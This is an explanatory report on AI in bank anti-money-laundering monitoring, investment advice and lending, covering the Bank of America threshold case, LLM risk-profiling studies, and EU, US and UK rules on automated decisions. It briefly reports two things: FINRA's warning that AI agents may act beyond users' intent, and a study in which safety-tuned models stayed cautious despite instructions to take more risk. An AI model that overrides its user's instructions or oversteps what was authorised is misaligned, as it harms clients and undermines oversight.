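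Hong Kong's supervisor has put more pressure on banks to adopt AI than Britain's has. In September 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to study whether they could use AI to monitor suspicious activity, and to submit the results with a plan by the end of March 2025. A British bank can keep its old rules without submitting such a plan, as long as it shows that they work.

### Why banks report too much and read too little

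Authorities often fine firms for missing or late reports. In October 2026 the OCC fined American Express's bank $350 million, partly for filing reports late, according to *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026). In March of that year FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million, which Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) calls the largest penalty a broker-dealer has received under the Bank Secrecy Act. Authorities rarely penalize firms for needless reports, and US law protects banks from lawsuits by customers they have reported.

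A simple calculation shows how this encourages over-reporting. Once an investigator has read a file, filing a report saves the bank money, on average, if

p × q × F > k,

where p is the probability that the case deserves a report, q is the chance that the authorities would discover a missing one, F is the cost to the bank if they did, and k is the cost of filing. Suppose that filing costs $200, that the authorities discover 5% of missing reports, and that each discovery costs the bank $100,000. Filing is then cheaper whenever p exceeds 4%. At that level, 24 of every 25 reports would be unnecessary. The calculation leaves out the cost to the customers and to the police.

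The same incentives can discourage a bank from reading alerts. In the earlier example, the model dismisses 8,760 alerts, 30 of which should have been reported. At an assumed $50 each, reading them all would cost $438,000. If the bank leaves them unread, its expected penalty is $150,000 (30 missing reports × a 5% chance of discovery × a $100,000 penalty). Even if investigators caught every error, reading the alerts would save money only if the authorities discovered more than about 15% of missing reports. A bank that considered only its own costs would therefore leave too many dismissed alerts unread and report too many of the cases its staff did read.

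Banks also face some pressure to avoid false alarms. Gibson Dunn describes reports that federal prosecutors have subpoenaed banks for the names of people whose accounts they closed and the reasons for the closures. These investigations concern closed accounts rather than needless reports of suspicious activity, but a bank that escalates honest customers too readily may also close more of their accounts.

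Investigators' incentives to report weak cases can affect what a model flags. A model trained on a bank's past reports will learn to flag the weak cases that cautious investigators reported. A language model that follows a written policy will also flag weak cases if the policy tells staff to report whenever they are in doubt.

### Dismissing alerts or ranking them

A bank that worries about missed reports may prefer a model that only ranks alerts. The model leaves every alert open, so the bank can say that no machine cleared a customer. JevRisk, the scoring system described earlier, works this way.

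Ranking alerts protects the bank only if someone eventually reads the low-ranked ones. Suppose the model ranks the 10,000 alerts and investigators have time for the top 1,240. If those are the alerts the model would otherwise have escalated, the bank misses the same 30 cases. The bank may be worse off, because thousands of open alerts show that it had warnings and did nothing about them.

Ranking lets investigators read further down the list in a quiet month. It also lets the bank check how many files just below the usual stopping point deserve a report, which compliance staff call below-the-line testing. If one in 200 of those files does, the stopping point may be reasonable, but if one in three does, the bank is stopping too early.

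### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

On 13 October 2026, FinCEN fined Bank of America, the second largest bank in the US, $1.2 billion. According to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026), the bank admitted willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Treasury found that it had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. The OCC imposed a $750 million penalty, its largest ever. According to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026), this sum counts towards the $1.2 billion, and suspicious transactions are not proof of crime.

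According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), Bank of America's monitoring system, Event Processor, gave each alert points and opened a case only when a customer's total reached 20 within 13 months. Some high-risk factors earned a single point, so a customer whose alerts involved only those factors would have needed 20 of them before an investigator looked. The threshold was "initially set by stakeholder judgment" and stayed in place until December 2023.

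The bank's own tests showed that the 20-point threshold was too high. Between 38% and 45% of the groups of alerts just below it deserved a report, compared with only 22% of the alerts that the model escalates in the earlier example. A flaw this large is easy to find. If 40% of those groups deserved a report, the chance that a random sample of ten would contain none that did is about 0.6%.

Managers had the test results and did not act on them for years. In 2021 the bank changed the points, lowering them overall, and described the exercise in terms of "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of reports. In 2023 its head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had gone badly. The second test's conclusion was that the system was "working as intended".

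After the bank lowered the threshold, it reviewed past activity and found nearly 8,900 missed reports, covering almost $4 billion. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) reports that the bank expected the lower threshold to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees, or about one investigation per new employee per working day. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $75 million a year. Legal 500 reports that the bank probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

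Merrill Lynch, the bank's wealth management business, relied on the same software and the same badly chosen threshold. AML Intelligence reports that Merrill considered filing a report only when a group of alerts scored at least 20. In mid-2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Merrill $7.5 million for failing to file many reports between April 2020 and September 2024, according to The Manila Times (2026). Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

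### Was it overreliance on automation?

The law firm Jones Walker thinks the case illustrates "the risks of overreliance on automated monitoring". Its *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) mentions the case only briefly, as a warning that banks cannot hand their compliance duties to technology. *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* (Jarvis, 2026) describes a similar concern among compliance officers.

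A program added up each customer's risk points, and customers who scored below 20 were not investigated, although a person reading their files would have found many of them suspicious. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, describe two further faults. When an analyst cleared an alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria, so one mistaken clearance could let many payments through. The bank had also set the points for some cash-related risks to zero for certain exempt customers, who could still be laundering money.

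The first of these faults could also affect a language model. Some systems show the model earlier cases that resemble the new one, as the alert-sorting system by Torres and colleagues does. If an investigator wrongly cleared one of those cases, the model may repeat the mistake.

But most of the findings concern people who ignored what the system had flagged and its testers had reported. Crowley and Priamursky cite the OCC's finding that from 2019 to 2023, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured was never investigated. In 2024 about 200,000 of the software's alerts had no investigator assigned, and the bank did not have enough staff to read them. The OCC (2024) had identified both problems in a December order, which criticised the thresholds for opening cases and the lack of resources for investigating them.

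More than a year after that order, the bank was still failing to escalate suspicious activity, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The OCC also found that compliance staff lacked expertise and that the bank's auditors had missed long-standing problems.

The Treasury even criticised the bank for relying on outside inquiries "over its own internal, automated controls", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Bank Of America Fined $1.2 Billion For Failing To Report $5 Billion* (2026). For several years, outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations.

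The bank sometimes overruled investigators who had reached the right conclusion. Legal 500 describes two online car auction businesses that received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. Many were for just under $3,000, the amount at which a buyer has to show identification, like the café owner's deposits of just under $10,000. In 2022 compliance staff recommended closing one customer's accounts, citing more than 100 money-laundering cases. The customer's relationship managers called it "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to limit the risk instead. More human involvement would not have helped in that case, because staff had already examined the customer and the bank rejected their advice.

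The bank used a badly set threshold to limit how much work reached its staff, and kept using it after tests had shown how much it missed. That describes the case better than "overreliance on automation" does, and it also fits FinCEN's remedy better. The bank must hire a consultant to assess whether its monitoring technology is effective and must keep that technology under appropriate oversight, but it may continue using it. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *US Hits Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026), the bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology, had thousands of employees working against financial crime and was far along with the necessary improvements.

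The case provides no direct evidence about language models. Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all, and the systems they describe followed fixed rules. Such systems treat identical inputs the same way every time, but the bank still missed thousands of reports.

A language model could have read the groups below 20 points at little cost and suggested which ones to investigate. But the bank would still have needed people to investigate them, and its managers had already shown they preferred a shorter queue. Lowering the threshold did not solve everything either, since many transactions with signs of Chinese money-laundering networks passed through the bank afterward.

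### What firms have deployed

HSBC uses Google's AML AI, the best-known AI system for anti-money-laundering work in live use at a large bank. The system, which is not a language model, learns from a bank's transactions, customer records and past investigations, and gives each customer a risk score. When Google launched AML AI in June 2023, Google reported that HSBC had found two to four times as much suspicious activity as before while cutting alerts by more than 60%.

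In the earlier example, this would turn 10,000 alerts and 300 reports into at most 4,000 alerts and 600 to 1,200 reports. The share of alerts that deserved a report would rise from 3% to at least 15%, and perhaps to 30% or more. These figures rest on HSBC's own measurements, published by the company that sells the product. The measurements count activity that HSBC's staff judged suspicious, so they cannot measure how much laundering the new system still misses.

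For customers with high scores, the system only recommends an investigation, and an investigator decides the case. Nobody investigates customers below HSBC's cut-off unless something else prompts a review, so the system in effect decides those cases alone. Event Processor divided customers in the same way, although people set its points by judgement rather than from data. Whether HSBC's cut-off is reasonable depends on what its staff would find if they investigated customers just below it.

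Banks have been more tentative about giving such work to language models. In February 2026 Goldman Sachs' chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC that the bank had spent six months working with Anthropic on agents for accounting and for vetting new clients. The agents were still at an early stage, but Argenti expected to launch them soon. When HSBC announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral in December 2025, it named anti-money-laundering checks as a possible future use.

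Language models are easier to introduce for paperwork. A compliance officer at a small US bank told Jones Walker that AI had greatly reduced the time compliance staff spent on administrative tasks. This is one anecdote, and the officer did not say which tasks, but a person can usually check such work before it affects a customer.

Writing suspicious activity reports is an obvious use for language models, because each report must explain in writing what happened and why it looks suspicious. *Co-Investigator AI*, a 2025 paper by Naik and colleagues, describes a group of language-model agents that draft these reports. Some agents plan the work, identify the likely type of crime and gather outside information. Another checks the draft, and a separate layer protects private data. A human investigator then reviews and revises the text.

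This is mostly drafting, but the agents also influence the investigator's view of the case when they suggest a type of crime. A mistake in the draft can cause trouble even if the decision to report was right. IBTimes UK notes that some of Bank of America's reports contained inaccurate information. Investigators therefore have to check the draft against the transactions, which uses up some of the time the draft saves.

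| System | Task | Degree of delegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AML AI at HSBC | Scoring customers for investigation | Recommending above the cut-off, in effect deciding alone below it | Live |
| Goldman Sachs' agents | Vetting new clients | Depends on whether an employee approves each client | In development in February 2026 |
| HSBC's work with Mistral | Anti-money-laundering checks | Not specified | Possible future use in December 2025 |
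| Co-Investigator AI | Writing suspicious activity reports | Drafting, with some recommending | Research system |

US law would let a bank use an agent to vet a new client without a person approving each case. In the EU, from July 2027, an agent could collect the documents, compare them with company registers and recommend whether to accept the client, but under Article 76 it could not make that decision alone.

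## Investment advice and lending

A bank must not tell the café owner that it suspects her, so she cannot object when a model escalates an alert about her. She can object more easily when she asks for investment advice or a loan, because she sees the result and the firm owes her duties. An adviser must recommend something suitable for her. A lender that refuses her must usually be able to explain why, and in Europe she can often demand that a person review her case.

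### What makes advice suitable

Suppose the café owner has $50,000 in savings and wants to buy her premises in three years. A recommendation is suitable if it fits her aims, her means and her tolerance for loss. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's market regulators. Its statement *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) adds her knowledge and experience of investing to these criteria. EU law also requires the adviser to explain to her in writing why the recommendation suits her.

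A client's tolerance for loss depends on how she feels about losing money and how much she can afford to lose, and the two can conflict. A client saving to buy business premises may feel relaxed about a 30% fall in the stock market, even though it would leave her unable to buy them. An adviser who records only her attitude would put too much of her money in shares.

Many firms reduce all this to a label such as conservative, moderate or aggressive, and each label has a standard mix of investments. Rating a client is therefore a classification task much like sorting alerts. Here too the firm has only an approximation of the true label, such as a formula or an experienced adviser's view.

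### Models that rate the same investor differently

In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) compared language models with a scoring formula. They wrote 1,720 investor profiles, each with 16 relevant facts, such as age, debts, emergency savings and investment experience. The formula assigns points for each fact and adds them up, giving a score between −14 and 28. Scores up to 5 count as conservative, 6 to 15 as moderate and 16 or more as aggressive. Each profile also included a name, a gender and one of ten countries, which the formula ignores.

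| | Conservative profiles | Moderate profiles | Aggressive profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −5.0 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 11.8 | 20.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.3 | 12.9 | 21.1 |
| Mistral Small | 6.5 | 14.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7 | 14.2 | 21.9 |

The models nearly agreed about aggressive investors and disagreed most about conservative ones, whom a mistake would hurt most. GPT-4o mini's average score for conservative profiles falls in the moderate range, so a firm using it would probably sell many conservative clients a riskier mix of investments than a firm using GPT-4o would. Gemini's average is close to the cutoff between conservative and moderate, where a one-point difference between runs could change the label.

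Every model also gave cautious investors much higher scores than the formula did. Part of that gap may come from the test, because the instructions given to the models did not fully match the formula. For example, the formula adds two points for someone who invests less than 10% of their income each month, while the instructions subtracted one. This mismatch can account for only three points of the gap, which ranged from seven to 13, and it does not explain why the models differed from one another.

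The paper puts more emphasis on country and gender. Its abstract concludes that the models' scores varied significantly with both and that this violates financial rules, but the measured differences are small. The standard deviation between countries was between 0.13 and 0.45 points on a scale of 42. In one of the larger gaps, GPT-4o's average score for moderate investors was 12.3 for Nigerians and 10.7 for Chinese. Men scored higher than women in some countries and lower in others. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. A firm should still remove these details from the file when they are irrelevant to the advice, but its choice of model would affect cautious clients far more.

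### A steady model can be steadily unsuitable

Models seem to differ in their willingness to take risks, as well as in how they read a profile. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five standard tests of risk preference, repeating each test 100 times. In one, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it on a gamble that lost 67% of the time and otherwise paid two and a half times the stake. Some models consistently bet everything and others bet little or nothing. The models also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and their average ratings ranged from 0.0 to 8.11.

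Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona", but the strength of the evidence varies by test. When the researchers multiplied the sums in a realistic investment task by 100, the models' original ranking from cautious to bold accounted for 95% of the variation in the new one. In a choice between six gambles, it accounted for only 45%. The researchers also asked about each model's own preferences, without mentioning a client. A model that would gamble its own imaginary $10 might still follow a client's instruction to be careful.

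Suppose two models' preferences do carry over into their advice. The café owner says she can't afford to lose more than 10% of her $50,000. One model always puts 30% of it in shares and the rest in bonds, and the other always puts 70% in shares. If shares then fall by 30% while the bonds earn 4%, she loses 6.2% ($3,100) with the first model and 19.8% ($9,900) with the second. Each model is consistent, but the second model's advice is always unsuitable for her.

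Both models would pass a repeat-run test, so a firm needs a standard from outside the model. It could set a maximum share of risky assets for each kind of client and check the model's recommendations against those limits. Some disagreement within the limits is harmless. Two good human advisers might recommend 25% and 30% in shares, and both recommendations could be suitable.

The standard also protects clients when a supplier changes the model. Ouyang and colleagues further trained five models on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The models became more cautious with money, and some stayed cautious even when told to take more risk. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. A supplier that makes a model safer in conversation could therefore shift every client's portfolio towards bonds without anyone at the advice firm deciding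 to. That could be as unsuitable for a young client saving over 40 years as too much risk would be for the café owner.

### Portfolios written by chatbots

In *Biased echoes*, published in the journal PLOS One, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked the chatbots ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. They varied the investor's age (15, 30 or 50) and stated willingness to take risks, and repeated the question ten times for each of the 27 combinations of chatbot, age and risk. They then compared the 270 recommended portfolios with a fund that tracks the world stock market.

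The chatbots put over 93% of the stock investments into American companies, compared with 59% in the world fund. More than half of the money went into single stocks or funds whose managers pick stocks, and the average fees were higher. Up to 28% went into the three most heavily traded stocks of the previous three months, compared with 9% in the fund. The chatbots in the first test are now very old, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same tendencies when Winder and colleagues repeated it. These newer models concentrated their investments even more in a few industries.

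These portfolios are riskier than the world fund in several ways, but that does not settle whether they were suitable. The fund consists entirely of shares, so it would be a poor choice for a 50-year-old who dislikes risk. On one of the measures, a portfolio can also score as riskier because it is cautious. For cautious investors, Copilot put over 46% of the money into government investments, mainly bond funds, which the study recorded as a high concentration in one sector.

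The requests left out the investor's income, debts and plans, which a human adviser would have to ask about before recommending anything. The experiment cannot show how often a chatbot would have asked about them, because the researchers discarded any reply without a usable portfolio and tried again. About 95% of the recommendations carried a disclaimer, but a disclaimer does not make a portfolio suitable for the investor.

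Better instructions helped somewhat. Instructing ChatGPT to avoid poor diversification, concentration and active management reduced the American share to about 80% and largely removed the preference for recently popular stocks. Instructing it to avoid management fees had much less effect. Investors can only write such instructions if they already know about the mistakes, and those investors are the least likely to need the advice.

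### What securities regulators expect

Regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to language models. ESMA's statement holds a firm's management responsible for its decisions whether a person or an AI tool makes them, including when employees use ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. ESMA expects firms to check information before it reaches clients, review the results afterwards, and tell clients when they are talking to a chatbot. Firms are also expected to test their systems under extreme market conditions and record how they use AI, including any changes to the algorithms. The statement does not require a person to approve each recommendation. It asks firms to test for "reliability" but sets no specific limit on how many answers may change.

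In 2027, the European regulator ESMA and national regulators will jointly review how firms use AI in investment services, according to Teleborsa's *L'ESMA e le autorità nazionali esamineranno l'uso dell'AI nei servizi di investimento* (2026). They will examine chatbots and tools that support investment decisions, who is responsible for the outputs, and how firms prevent misleading answers and keep adequate human oversight.

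In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule was meant to stop firms from using such technology to steer investors' behaviour in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investor. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue a final version and that any future rule would need a new proposal.

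The proposal concerned biased advice, not inconsistent advice, so its withdrawal matters less here than it might seem. US investment advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's best interest. It requires them to have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. Brokers owe retail customers a similar duty under Regulation Best Interest. An adviser whose model recommends 30% in shares on Monday and 70% on Tuesday, for the same client with the same goals, would struggle to show that both recommendations were in the client's best interest.

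FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that a long chain of steps can be hard to reconstruct. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person involved, how to restrict what an agent may do and how to track its actions. These are suggestions, but FINRA's ordinary rules on supervision and customers' interests apply whatever technology the broker uses.

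Britain's FCA takes the same approach. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice but no new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Consumer Duty already requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the FCA expects firms to test those outcomes across different kinds of customer. It found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so nobody knew where to take problems. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) adds that the FCA accepts a firm may be unable to explain a complex system in technical detail, but customers should still know when a firm is using AI, what its limits are, and what they can do if it goes wrong.

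### Assistants, fixed portfolios and direct advice

The safest common use of a language model in investment advice is to assist a human adviser. In 2023, for example, Morgan Stanley introduced an assistant that answers its advisers' questions from the bank's own research. An adviser can discard a bad answer before the client hears it, but only if the adviser notices the mistake. The experiments on human review showed that a model's fluent explanations can make mistakes harder to notice.

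Automated portfolio services, often called robo-advisers, served clients directly long before ChatGPT. A typical service asks a fixed set of questions, adds up the answers and assigns one of several ready-made portfolios, so identical answers always lead to the same portfolio. The firm can test every possible combination of answers in advance, though the questions may be crude and the portfolios poorly chosen. Bagattini and colleagues report that language models had a limited role in these services in mid-2024, such as asking the user for information. Three of the 20 workshop participants who answered said their organisation already used language models to communicate with the public or customers.

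A firm can use the model to talk with the client and fixed rules to choose the portfolio. If the café owner writes that she "could live with losing a bit", the model might record a loss tolerance of 5% on one run and 15% on another. The firm can show her the figure and ask her to confirm it, so that she can correct it before it affects her money.

Direct advice from a language model without such rules is harder to justify. According to Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, the FCA's review found in July 2026 that firms still broadly kept people involved. In a survey reported by the FCA, a fifth of people said they were likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they had set.

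Many people already get advice from general-purpose chatbots instead of regulated firms. Among less experienced British investors aged 18 to 40, four in five have used AI to help with investing, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on such a tool's advice and lose money. In the wider population, 16% of people use AI for personal finance, mainly to explain or compare information, according to Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review*.

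An FCA board member has warned that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice is blurring (Professional Adviser, *FCA*, 2026). If the rules make a bank's carefully limited assistant too expensive or too cautious, its customers may turn to a general chatbot that gives advice without checking their debts and is not required to ensure that the advice is suitable.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

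Lending has stricter rules on automation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Under the article's three exceptions, a lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can still insist on human intervention, give her side of the case and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a lender could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Britain has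 already relaxed its version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions that do not use especially sensitive data, as long as similar safeguards are in place.

The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. A lender could buy a score from a credit agency, have an employee glance at it, and argue that a person had decided. The agency could argue that it had only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and told her only in broad terms how it calculated scores.

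The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, the applicant would have lost her protection, because the lender did not know how the agency had produced the score and the agency would not have had to tell her.

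Suppose a supplier's language model labels each loan application "approve" or "refuse", and loan officers follow the label 98% of the time. The lender may say the model only recommends, but under this ruling a court could well treat the label as the decision. The ruling sets no percentage at which this happens. Evidence that officers look at the documents and sometimes disagree with the label for good reasons would help the lender more than a signature on every file.

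Under a 2023 EU consumer credit directive whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. She can also obtain a clear explanation, express her view and request a review. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages or lending to companies.

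### The right to an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. It might be enough to tell her how much different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court rather than simply refuse. The authority or court then weighs her right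 to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

The law requires a firm to explain the principles it actually applied. A language model's written rationale may not reflect those principles, even if it is short and easy to read.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes making overseers aware of automation bias. Lenders that use such a system must assign oversight to competent people, but the Act does not require a person to approve every loan. Someone who receives an adverse decision based on the system's output can ask what role the system played.

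The Act requires, in general terms, that high-risk systems achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. It sets no maximum flip rate, but a supplier that had never run the same application through its system twice would find it hard to show that the system met this requirement.

The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a lender that introduces a language model now has about a year before they apply. The data protection and consumer credit rules already apply.

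Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the high-risk category. Yet the lender will refuse the café owner whether a model concludes that her bank statement is forged or that she is a poor credit risk. The model that checks for forgery may fall under the exemption, even though a false finding of forgery could do her more harm. She would still have her rights under Article 22 if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

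### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law gives loan applicants no general right to a human decision, but it has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The duty covers small businesses as well as consumers, with some differences in form.

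Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, "you failed to reach the required score" is not an acceptable reason. The lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, even if it finds its own model hard to interpret.

Conventional scorecards make it fairly easy to give reasons for refusing credit. A scorecard gives points for each fact about the applicant and compares the total with a cut-off. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a method in which the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Suppose the café owner applies for a loan and the cut-off is 180 points.

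| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts compared with income | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Years in business | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Savings | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Payment record | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | 60 |

The lender would give her debts and her short time in business as its reasons. Anyone with the same scorecard would get the same ones, and she could check whether the facts behind them are right.

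### Can a model that flips give true reasons?

A language model has no table of points for the lender to consult. To find out what affected a decision, the lender has to change details of the application and rerun the model repeatedly, as an auditor would. Suppose the lender changes the café owner's debts, which the model's output listed as the reason for refusing her.

| Refusals with her real debts | Refusals with her debts halved | What the lender could truthfully tell her |
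|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5% | Her debts were the reason |
| 60% | 10% | Her debts made a refusal much more likely, but the result could have gone either way |
| 60% | 57% | Her debts made little difference |

In the first row, the stated reason is true in the ordinary sense because the model so rarely changes its decision. In the third row it is false, even if the model includes it in every rationale. The middle row is harder to judge because the applicant's debts are a real factor, so naming them may satisfy Regulation B. But they do not explain why she was refused when the model would have approved the same file in four runs out of ten.

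The European standard makes the problem clearer. If the lender has to tell the applicant what change in her data would have produced a different result, then in the middle row it would have to say that no change was needed. Few lenders would want to send a letter saying that, and an applicant who received one would have good reason to demand a review.

Making the model repeatable does not fully solve this. With fixed settings, the lender could show that it would always refuse an applicant with the same file. But if the order of her documents had tipped a close case, that order would be the true reason for the refusal. A lender that found this could not truthfully say that her debts were the deciding factor.

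Lenders can avoid most of the difficulty by giving the language model a smaller task. Golec and AlabdulJalil describe hybrid systems in which a language model extracts credit indicators from text and a conventional model combines them with other data. If the language model only reads the café owner's accounts and enters her monthly debt payments, the lender can base its decision and its reasons on the scorecard. The model may still misread $1,500 as $15,000, but she can recognise and correct that error. The approach works less well when the model makes a judgement, such as rating how convincing her business plan is. That rating can be inconsistent, and she has little to check if the lender tells her only that its system found the plan unconvincing.

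This design gives up some of what makes language models attractive, since a scorecard ignores any information that does not fit its fields. JevRisk's loan results suggest that this may matter little for an established lender. A new lender with few past loans has more to gain from a language model, but less evidence to find the model's mistakes.

### Who is harmed, who can complain and when errors show

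| | Investment advice | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the error | The client | The applicant after a wrong refusal; the lender, and often the borrower, after a wrong approval |
| Who can complain | Clients of regulated firms, but generally not users of general chatbots | Applicants, who can ask for reasons in the US and often for a human review in the EU |
| When the error shows | Often years later, after a fall in the market | Within months for many bad approvals; almost never for wrong refusals |

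A client with an unsuitable portfolio may be pleased with it for years. In Winder and colleagues' study, the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did about as well as the world fund over the following 18 months, after adjusting for volatility, probably because technology shares were rising. A client who looked only at her returns would have had no reason to complain about the concentration. By the time the market falls, the firm may have replaced the model several times.

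A borrower knows immediately when she has been rejected, and her legal rights start then, but she can't tell whether the rejection was a mistake. If the model gives inconsistent answers to the same application, applying again may give her some evidence, though repeated applications can hurt her credit record. Complaints will therefore reveal some errors in how lenders handle data and few in the model's predictions.

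A lender can measure its wrong refusals by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model refused and seeing how many repay. Suppose it lends $5,000 each to 200 of them. If 15% default and the lender loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the test costs $90,000 before counting interest from the other loans. The lender would then know, to within about five percentage points, the default rate among the people it refuses. It would have to limit the loans to people who could plausibly afford them, since a default also harms the borrower.

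An advice firm cannot learn much from an experiment like this, because it might have to wait ten years for a market fall that reveals the difference. But ordinary code can check every portfolio against the firm's written limits before the client sees it. For example, it can block any plan that puts more than 30% in shares for someone who needs the money within three years. The check works even if the model classifies the same client inconsistently, as long as the firm has chosen sensible limits and recorded the client's answers correctly.
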